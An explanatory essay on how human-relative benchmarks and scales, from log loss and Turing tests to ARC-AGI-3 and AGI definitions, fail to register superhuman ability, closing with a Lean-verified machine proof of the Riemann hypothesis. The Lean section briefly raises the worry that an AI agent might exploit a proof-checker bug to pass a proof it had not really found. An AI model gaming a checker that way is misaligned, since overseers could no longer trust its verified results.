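A language model reads a text from left to right. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model to reduce its log loss. For each token this is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit, and if it gave it one eighth, the loss is 3 bits. Researchers average the loss over many tokens to get L. They often report perplexity, 2^L, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss.

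Suppose people finish a certain sentence with "tea" half the time and "coffee" half the time. A model can't do better than give each word a probability of one half, which costs 1 bit on average. If it gives "tea" 90 percent and "coffee" 10 percent, it loses 1.74 bits. In general, if p stands for the true frequencies and q for the model's probabilities,

L = H(p) + D(p‖q).

The entropy, H(p), is the uncertainty that remains even when the true frequencies are known. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q), is the extra loss from the model's errors. It is zero only when the model's probabilities match the human frequencies exactly.

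Log loss therefore measures resemblance to human text. But being human doesn't guarantee the best score, as it does for the human witness in a Turing test. People often guess wrong when predicting the next word of a stranger's article, so a machine has room to do better than they do.

### Harder to predict than to write

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that predicting internet text can require more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had. His reason was that writers often know or do things that their readers would find very hard to work out.

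One example uses hash functions, which turn any input into a string of fixed length. They are easy to compute but designed to be very hard to reverse. Imagine a web page that lists hashes, each followed by the input that produced it. If the input is eight random lower-case letters, the writer picks the letters and runs the function once. A reader who sees only the hash faces about 209 billion possible inputs. A predictor that can't reverse the hash can only spread its probability evenly over them, for a loss of 37.6 bits, while one that could reverse it would lose almost nothing.

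Less artificial text can be just as hard to predict. A news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen, and the results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found. People also spend hours writing passages that a model has to predict in a fixed number of steps. Predicting human mistakes can also take skill. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows you well enough to guess which errors you will make and who makes them when she plays you, though she need not be as error-prone herself.

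The hash example applies to prediction, but not to every kind of imitation. Yudkowsky points out that a machine could easily produce a convincing list of hashes if it only had to fool a detector. It could choose the inputs first, as the writer did. A Turing test judge is such a detector, so the machine can pass without reversing a hash. If the judge supplies a hash and asks for the input, the human witness won't know it either, and the machine's best reply is that it doesn't know.

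Yudkowsky also called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being an actual human. Several people who replied to the post objected that a task can have unlimited difficulty without the system trained on it becoming very able, and that almost any task, including calculating digits of pi, leaves room for improvement beyond human level. The objectors seem right. Training on human text does still reward better prediction after a model has passed human level, and most of them accepted this narrower claim. How far a model gets depends on its design, its data and how much computing power its developer uses. One reply from 2024 added that the question was starting to matter less in practice, since developers were by then also training models on machine-generated data and on people's ratings of the models' answers.

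### Specifying human limits

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) want to make a future general AI safer by holding it to human limits, and they ask how hard those limits would be to specify.

Their argument uses a definition from the theory of computation, in which one problem is at least as hard as another if a solution to it would quickly yield a solution to the other. They define an "AI-problem" as any problem that all of humanity together could solve. Any such problem can become a question in a Turing test, so passing the test in general is at least as hard as solving any of them. A complete specification of human limits would include which questions a person can answer in a given time and which answers people are likely to give. A machine could use it to pass the test, so writing the specification must be at least as hard as passing.

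Imitating human errors takes knowledge. In a well-known experiment, people read a description of a woman called Linda and judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A good imitator has to know when people make this mistake, regardless of what it knows about probability.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy's heading for this part of the paper, "Avoiding Superintelligence requires Superintelligence", overstates what their argument shows. They define AI-problems as problems that humanity can collectively solve. The reduction therefore shows that a full specification needs humanity's combined abilities, which exceed those of any one person but not those of the best person in each field. The reduction is also informal, because a Turing test isn't a precisely defined computational problem.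 Rough limits are much easier to set, and the paper recommends some, such as giving the machine no more than 10 gigabytes of storage so that it can't hold Wikipedia.

### People against language models

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, compared people and models at guessing each next token in passages from web pages. The sixty people saw the right answer after every guess. In 18,530 guesses they were right 29 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-3 was right 56 percent. GPT-Neo-125M, a model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, also beat every person. Practice didn't help much, since the seven people who made over 500 guesses each were right between 26 and 32 percent of the time.

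Some of this gap exists because the players were unfamiliar with the way models divide text into tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably, but the models still led.

The guessing game doesn't measure log loss, because players named only one token at a time, and nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 of them. To estimate log loss, another experiment showed 54 people passages with two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by the language model GPT-2 small. They chose from 11 probabilities to show how likely each token was to be the real one. From 1,640 of these comparisons, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that people's log loss was worse than GPT-2 small's. The estimate is rough because some players found the scoring confusing, and people may be worse at stating probabilities than at forming expectations.

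These results show that log loss has no ceiling at human level, since even weak models of that period scored better than people. They also show that a good score may be weak evidence of other abilities. GPT-2 predicted text better than people did but wrote less coherently, so a judge would probably have had little trouble telling them apart. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, but a predictor has to give suitable probabilities to all of them. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have predicted better because they store more general knowledge than people do, and that a model can predict well and still plan poorly.

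### Outplaying the players it learned from

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that learns only from weak chess players can play better than they do. They trained models on the written moves of Lichess games, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. The models weren't told the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against weakened versions of the engine Stockfish.

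The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, but only at a temperature close to zero, where a model almost always plays the move it assigns the highest probability. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players.

Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a majority vote. A model that copies a group exactly is in effect imitating a random member at each move. Its average result is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them. Lowering the temperature changes this by favouring the moves that were already most popular. At temperature τ, the model raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

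Suppose 40 percent of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60 percent split evenly among six bad ones. The best move then wins the vote even though most players miss it. The last column below gives an ideal judge's accuracy after seeing one move.

| Temperature | Model plays the best move | Ideal judge right after one move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact imitation) | 40 percent | 50 percent |
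| 0.5 | 73 percent | 66 percent |
| 0.25 | 98 percent | 79 percent |
| Near 0 | 100 percent | 80 percent |

So the model plays better when it is less like the players it learned from. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from people without being limited to their level, but it doesn't show that a model can exceed that level while closely resembling them. At temperature 1, where the model copies the players as closely as it can, in theory it won't outplay the best of them.

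The vote works only when people make different mistakes. If 60 percent of players make the same mistake, the model will make it every time. This may be why the third model did not outplay the people it learned from, since Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves it was trained on. Most of the gain from lowering the temperature came from a small number of positions. The first model's estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

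A rating of 1500 is still ordinary for an amateur, so these models outperformed their reference population without becoming superhuman. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Better predictors, worse models of readers

Psychologists also use next-word prediction to study reading. People read a word more slowly when they don't expect it, so a model whose predictions resemble a reader's expectations should predict how long the reader spends on each word. Psychologists usually measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which is the same −log₂ q as the model's loss on that word.

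For years, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found the reverse among 17 newer models from three families. The study used data from 181 people who pressed a key to reveal each word of a story, and eye movements from 10 people reading newspaper editorials. Within every family, the smallest model matched reading times best and each larger one did worse.

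The larger models mispredicted reading times mainly for nouns and adjectives, especially names. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" such a high probability that it predicts a shorter reading time than people need. In a follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), the match between predicted and human reading times improved until a model had trained on about two billion tokens, then declined.

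A test without judges can also penalize superhuman ability in this way. The model's score rises as it learns what readers know and falls as it learns more than they do. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) attribute the fall to two ways in which models remember more than people. A child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while the Llama 3 models trained on as many as 15 trillion and retained far more of what they read. A model can also look back at any earlier word in a long text, which a reader may have forgotten. Oh and Linzen recommend building models with humanlike memory, which is sensible for psychology, though such models would be worse products.

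Other studies make this explanation less certain:

- *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) tested models that forget recent words much as people do. They learned language better but matched reading times worse, the opposite of what the memory account suggests. The experiment also found no sign that the poorer match came from predicting rare words too well.
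- Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, think reading times depend largely on simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. Using eye movements from 470 people, they found that models matched readers best at about the stage of training when their predictions were closest to these statistics. A reader usually looks at a word for less than a quarter of a second, perhaps too briefly to use the whole sentence.
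- Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, looked inside 21 models. A model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can read off a provisional prediction at each one. The inner layers of large models matched readers as well as small models did, or better.

Kuribayashi and colleagues' finding suggests that a large model may form humanlike expectations on the way to better ones. Its final predictions, which are the ones users get, are still less humanlike than a smaller model's. *Vectors from Larger Language Models* (2025), however, compared models' internal activity with reading times and brain scans, and found that larger models did worse after it corrected for the greater number of values they had to fit to the data.

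If Michaelov and Levy are right, the models score badly because they use a sentence's context more fully than people have time to as they read. The low score would then reflect a difference in ability at that moment, and readers may well understand the same context a little later.

### Vision models and brain recordings

Researchers have also compared image-recognition programs with the brain by showing the same pictures to a program and a monkey, then testing how well the program's internal activity predicts the firing of the monkey's neurons. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 135 programs with recordings from two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. The programs that were best at labelling photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, tended to predict the neurons'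 activity less well. One program with 74 percent accuracy predicted it as well as another with 85 percent.

The accurate programs responded strongly to backgrounds, while the neurons responded to faces and objects. Linsley and colleagues then trained six programs to use the regions that people had marked as important for recognition. These predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the others without losing accuracy, so greater accuracy doesn't have to make a program less brainlike.

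Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the comparison to hundreds of programs. On one set of recordings, the match with neurons improved as the programs' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70 percent, then declined as accuracy rose further. EVA-02, a 2023 program that labelled pictures more accurately than people, matched the neurons no better than a small program from 2019, so the brain comparison alone would have shown no progress in those four years.

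In a larger study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) tested more than 600 programs against eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. Similarity to the brain rose with accuracy and then levelled off instead of declining. More accurate programs matched the brain better in all 84 regions they examined, and this remained true overall among programs with at least 40 percent accuracy.

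The two groups' results are closer than they seem. Similarity to the brain could fall slightly among the very best programs even if the trend across all programs above 40 percent is upward. Gokce and colleagues had only 12 programs trained on a larger scale than the rest, but similarity levelled off in those 12 as expected from the others, which is evidence against a steep decline. Both groups found that similarity stops improving much while accuracy continues to rise, so the evidence for a ceiling is stronger than the evidence for a decline.

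*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) shows how low the ceiling can be. It compared how well programs and other people's brains predict a person's brain activity, as recorded in scans. By one common measure, the best programs did as well as another person's brain or better, so in almost every region of the visual system, that measure can no longer rank them. Comparing patterns across regions still reveals differences between programs and brains.

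### What a perfect score requires and what a score reveals

Yudkowsky is right that a perfect predictor of human text would need superhuman ability, but we may not be able to tell from an excellent score whether a model has it. Suppose the hash list's inputs account for one token in a million. Missing all of them adds about 0.00004 bits to the average loss, which is too little to notice. It is much easier to test whether a model can reverse hashes by giving it some and counting how many it gets right.

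A model's loss doesn't show how close it is to perfect prediction, because nobody knows the true entropy of human writing. If a model has a loss of 3 bits per token, its prediction errors might account for most of that or hardly any of it. Log loss can rank two models that are both far better than people at prediction, but the ranking doesn't show what else they can do.

The objection is stronger when the judge is ideal. When such a judge reads text by a person, each token provides on average D(p‖q) bits of evidence that the machine didn't write it, which is exactly the model's extra loss. If that loss is only 0.05 bits per token, 200 tokens provide 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. To fool this judge through hours of questions on every subject, a machine would need extremely accurate knowledge of what people say, forget and get wrong, which human impersonators almost certainly lack.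 Passing would therefore be evidence of superhuman ability at modelling people, an exception to the rule that resemblance can show only human-level ability.

The exception is narrow, because a machine with just enough of this ability and one with far more would both win 50 percent of the time. Passing also wouldn't show whether the machine could do things people can't, since doing any of them in front of the judge would reveal that it's a machine.

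Real judges demand far less accuracy than this. Jones and Bergen's judges had only a few minutes, often made small talk, and sometimes mistook even ELIZA for the human. A machine can convince such judges even if its model of people has large errors, provided nobody thinks to look for them.

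## Scales of general intelligence built on the human profile

A measure can have a human ceiling even if it doesn't require a machine to pass as a person. Several groups now test AI systems on a range of abilities to see how close they are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. They give marks for right answers or efficient play, so they don't penalize a system for being faster or more accurate than people. But on tests where human-level performance earns full marks, a system can't raise its score by exceeding that level.

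### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental test results correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI.

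| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Mathematics is worth ten points, two each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, and the sample questions are roughly what a good student meets by the first year of university. GPT-5 already had all ten. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had helped solve long-standing open problems. On this scale, Astra couldn't get more than the ten points GPT-5 had. Reading speed is worth one point,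 so a system that reads a novel in seconds scores the same as one that reads as fast as an adult.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose this limit because they wanted to describe what one educated person can do, and they explicitly ruled out "a superhuman aggregate" of everything such people know between them. They also say current systems are far smarter than people at some tasks, but the total score leaves that out.

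A low score can also understate what a system can do, because the system may be able to do some work without an ability that a person would need for it. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories because it couldn't learn from one day's work and use it the next. Developers partly get around this by giving a model its old notes to reread. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they are inefficient and break down on projects lasting weeks.

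Most criticism of the total has been about these gaps. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system with no lasting memory should collect nine points for being fast. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the ordinary average because strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. It uses a family of averages,

M = ((x₁^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p),

where the x's are the ten scores. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give weak scores more influence, and at p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any one score is zero. Combining the results over a range of p gives GPT-5 about 24 percent instead of 57.

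This is a fair correction if the question is whether a system could replace a person in every kind of mental work. It also penalizes an alien mix of abilities much more heavily, and leaves the ceiling unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead and recommend publishing all ten scores with it.

### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has a few controls but no instructions, and must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public played the games at a test centre in San Francisco, with one attempt at each.

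The human baseline for a level, h, is the number of actions that the median player needed, counting only players who finished that level. If a system finishes it in a actions, its score is (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115 percent. (*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report, has a formula that squares the 1.15 too, which would allow 132 percent, but its text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115.) For a level with a baseline of 20 actions, the scores are:

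| System's actions | Score without the cap | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 percent | 4 percent |
| 40 | 25 percent | 25 percent |
| 20 | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 10 | 400 percent | 115 percent |
| 2 | 10,000 percent | 115 percent |

The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, with later levels counting for more. A second cap limits each game's score to 100 percent, so the overall score can't exceed that either. The extra 15 points available on a level can therefore only make up for a weaker level in the same game. In a game with five levels, a system that scored 115 percent on the first four could take about 19 percent more actions than the baseline on the last and still score 100 percent for the game.

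The cap is sensible because a single level could otherwise badly distort an average, as the last row of the table shows for a system that finds a two-action shortcut through a level that takes people 20 actions. Until April 2026 the limit was 100 percent per level. ARC Prize raised it because a player could beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still score below 100 percent overall.

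When the games came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. ARC Prize's *Results* for November list GPT-6.2 at 100.00 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. With scores this close to the maximum, the test is nearly useless for ranking the best models.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 98.6 percent at its highest reasoning setting, but the cap hides how far it surpassed the human baseline in efficiency. It used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and on average 51.7 percent fewer per level. Without the cap, a level finished with 51.7 percent fewer actions would earn about 429 percent.

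That result came from software that lets the model keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. With ARC Prize's standard software, which carries over only the notes the model writes, Astra scored 62.7 percent. So a low score may also reflect how testers connected a model to the game.

Soon after the launch, an online commentator, momom2, complained that the scoring makes it impossible to measure superhuman performance and comes close to a yes-or-no test of matching people. The complaint about superhuman performance is right, but calling it nearly a yes-or-no test turned out to be too strong. As models improved, they scored 10, 30 and 72 percent, and those differences were informative.

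momom2 also doubted the claim, which ARC Prize made at the launch, that humans score 100 percent. ARC Prize kept only games that at least two people had finished, and it sets the baseline from successful players. In the 25 public games, people finished just 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. The reference population is therefore somewhat better at these games than the people who walked into the test centre.

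Lifting the cap would help only up to a point, because every level needs some minimum number of actions. A system that always found the shortest route on its first try could not do better. As in chess, the game sets that limit, regardless of how well people play.

### Two systems that both score 60 percent

Suppose System A matches people on six of ten abilities and lacks the other four, while System B lacks the same four but is a hundred times as good as people at the other six. If each score is capped at human level, both systems average 60 percent.

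| Measure | System A | System B | Typical person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with a cap at human level | 60 percent | 60 percent | 100 percent |
| Average without a cap | 60 percent | 6,000 percent | 100 percent |
| Geometric mean, with or without a cap | 0 | 0 | 100 percent |

How much the difference matters depends on the work. If "a hundred times as good" means a hundred times as fast, B does 60 hours of work in 36 minutes. A 100-hour project that uses B's six abilities for 60 hours would then take 40.6 hours, with a person supplying the four missing abilities. If the project uses B's abilities for 99 hours, it would take about two hours. With System A, it would take 100 hours in both cases. A company or an army with B could have a large strategic advantage over one with A, even though the capped average would be the same for both systems.

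The uncapped average separates them, but one enormous strength can outweigh everything else. Suppose a pocket calculator does sums a million times as fast as a person and can do nothing else. If sums were one of the ten abilities, the calculator would average 10 million percent. It is also unclear what "a hundred times as good" would mean for an ability like understanding a story, where there is nothing obvious to count.

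### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without referring to people. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar when it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. A good agent will notice if the coins are biased and adjust its guesses.

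The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts eight times as much as one that takes 13.

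Legg and Hutter must weight environments unequally because there are infinitely many of them. They give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and predicts 10 is applying this principle, since a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next.

The score has an upper limit, set by an ideal agent that does as well as any agent could across all these environments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, places that agent at the far end of a continuum on which human level is just one point.

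Nobody can compute the score, because confirming that a program is the shortest one for an environment means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time before producing anything and others run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which is which. Even if K were known, there would be infinitely many environments to test. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test difficult to build. They instead run agents on a finite sample of randomly generated programs.

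The weights are also a problem because they depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. Chess would be a very simple environment in a language with chess built in, so the choice of language can change which of two agents ranks higher. In any ordinary language, an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10^−301, so success at most things people care about would hardly affect the total. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for combining them.

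So the definition is useful mainly because it shows that we can define general ability precisely without making people the standard. We can't use it to tell which of two real systems has more of that ability.

### The superhuman level

Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" sorts systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. Level 2 systems perform at least as well as the median skilled adult, Level 3 systems reach the 90th percentile, and Level 4 systems reach the 99th. Level 5 systems, called superhuman, outperform everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scheme's examples of narrow Level 5 systems, including AlphaZero, Stockfish and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. No general system had reached Level 5 at that time.

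This improves on the capped average. On each of the six abilities, System A would be at about Level 2 and System B at Level 5. But a percentile is a rank among people and can't exceed 100, so a System C ten thousand times as good as people would also be at Level 5. Stockfish 18 and 19 share that level too, although one is measurably stronger.

Genewein and colleagues add a higher threshold, artificial superintelligence, which they describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people. This is a better comparison for anyone worried about strategic advantage, because a system's likely rivals would be companies and governments. But it is a single threshold, so a system that had just crossed it would get the same label as one far beyond it.

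### Scales without a top

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes a Capabilities Index that has no maximum. It relies on a method called benchmark stitching, which combines results from many tests even though no model has taken all of them. The method gives each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope s, then finds the values that best fit the published results. The predicted score is

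1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

Suppose the slope is 1 and two models have capabilities of 5 and 8. On a test of difficulty 0, they score 99.3 and 99.97 percent, too close to show which is better. On a test of difficulty 6, they score 27 and 88 percent. The formula puts both tests on one scale. ARC Prize's results show a similar pattern. Ten of the entries have an identical 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest and easiest of its tests, but range from 89.2 to 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

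If people took the same tests, they would get a capability score too. Human level would then be one point on the scale, and higher scores would be possible. The index resembles Elo ratings in this respect, but with tests in place of opponents.

The weak point is the supply of hard tests. If a model answers every question correctly, the formula's fit keeps improving as C rises, so the data put no upper limit on C. Someone has to keep writing problems that the best models fail, and be able to tell when an answer is right.

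The index also reduces each model to a single number. This works as long as models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but it would describe System B badly, because System B is very good at six things and very poor at four. The units are also arbitrary. A gain of ten points means more success on the tests in the collection, and those tests may not measure anything that matters in a conflict. Genewein and colleagues consider benchmark stitching a sound basis for extrapolating progress, and these faults may be tolerable for that purpose.

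### Whether people should be the standard

There is a good case for keeping human-relative scales, because many questions about AI are about people and don't require a scale that goes past human level. Workers want to know which parts of their jobs a machine can't do yet. Genewein and colleagues point out that if many tasks still need humans, those tasks will become economic bottlenecks, so it is useful to know exactly where the gaps are. ARC Prize calls people "our only proof point of general intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's newer framework, says that creating a system with all human cognitive capabilities would be a historic moment and a philosophical milestone.

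The argument fails when people use the same scale to judge power or danger. Hendrycks and colleagues list several "strategically relevant" kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids and financial systems. Such a system might have a total score of 60, and anyone waiting for 100 would miss the danger, so dangers of this kind need their own thresholds.

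Chen and colleagues, writing in Nature in 2026, argue that current systems already have general intelligence, of an unfamiliar kind, despite their gaps. They say it is unreasonable to demand that a machine be good at everything, since no person is, and that a general intelligence needn't resemble ours. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* argues that AI seems uneven and people don't because we chose ourselves as the standard. People would look uneven too if they were scored on language models' strengths, such as reading a book in a minute and knowing something about every academic subject.

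*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) uses the standard of the well-educated adult to test a strong claim that AGI has arrived. The systems that Hendrycks and colleagues scored in 2025 don't pass, because the standard requires them to match that adult across the whole profile. This settles whether AGI has arrived only for people who accept that requirement. The scores are also old. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 suggests that newer models would do better at reasoning on the spot.

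Much of this dispute is about the word "general". Both sides could agree on all of GPT-5's scores and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues argue persuasively that human likeness is a poor requirement for intelligence. But calling a system generally intelligent doesn't show how able it is, and both A and B might qualify.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would drop the single scale. They want evaluators to assess whether a system's mix of strengths and weaknesses suits a particular role, whether working with it makes people more capable or more dependent, and whether its use is good for society as a whole. CHIA, a University of Cambridge research centre, summarises their August 2026 *Science* article, "The next Turing tests", in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026).

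The second of these would quickly distinguish the two systems in the example, since a person working with B could finish in two hours what takes 100 hours with A. But a profile doesn't rank systems, which is a problem for a government that wants to regulate the most capable ones. People also disagree about what is good for society, so two careful evaluators might reach opposite results.

Profiles alone don't remove the ceiling either. If each ability is capped at human level, A and B have the same profile as well as the same average, with six full bars and four empty ones. Each bar needs a scale that continues past human level. ARC Prize has done this for one ability in a chart that plots the number of actions Astra took on each level against the human baseline. Most of the points fall on the side of the line where Astra did better, and their distance from the line shows by how much.

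## Mathematical proofs found by machines and checked by machines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859. By the next day they had confirmed that the proof was correct without asking whether it looked like a person's work, although nobody had read all of it.

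The Riemann zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis states that every number at which the function equals zero has real part ½, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis implies the tightest possible limit on how much the number of primes below a given size can differ from the expected number.

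### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge released the proof only as code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A proof in a journal leaves out steps that an expert can fill in. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof includes every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Authors can save work by citing Lean's library, Mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

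A small part of Lean, called the kernel, has to check each step. Suppose a proof has already established that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4. If the next step is that 12 is even, the kernel accepts it because it follows from those two facts. If the next step is that 14 is a multiple of 4, the kernel rejects the proof because nothing established so far implies it. The kernel applies the same rules to the ten-millionth step as to the first, so a long proof only takes more computing time. The check doesn't depend on who wrote a step or whether a person would ever have thought of it.

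The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding them. Some users worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, but Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an agent try this unless asked to. The usual precaution is to run a proof through several independently written kernels, which are unlikely to share a bug.

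Breitner also supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. That proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent and that the computer runs the program correctly. Con-leche accepted Claude's Riemann proof, and so did kernels written by other people, so the check doesn't rely only on a program Claude wrote.

### Seventeen million lines

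Alpöge's proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Hales says that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, has about 500,000 lines and took 20 years of human work. At that rate, one person would need almost 700 years to write Alpöge's proof. A judge who knew these figures could easily tell it from a human proof.

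The kernels needed far less time. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. Another kernel, nanoda, took 28 minutes.

The people who develop Lean and Mathlib certified the proof on 21 November. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, two programs had confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several kernels had accepted every step.

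On the day Alpöge announced his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, of a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Within hours of its release, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Masullo's draft looked much more like a mathematician's work than Alpöge's code did, but this didn't help anyone find out whether the draft was correct.

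On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a new Lean proof of the same theorems. It had about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted it. The shorter proof might look less strange to a judge, but the kernels accepted both versions.

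### Who led at each stage

Alpöge says that he set the direction. He had noticed two ideas that worked together in a simpler problem, and he guided Claude to a similar setting for the real one. Claude then took the lead. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

One of Claude's suggestions was a very long chain of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Dealing with primes up to a trillion would require about a million lifts. This astonished Alpöge, who admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics the proof relies on.

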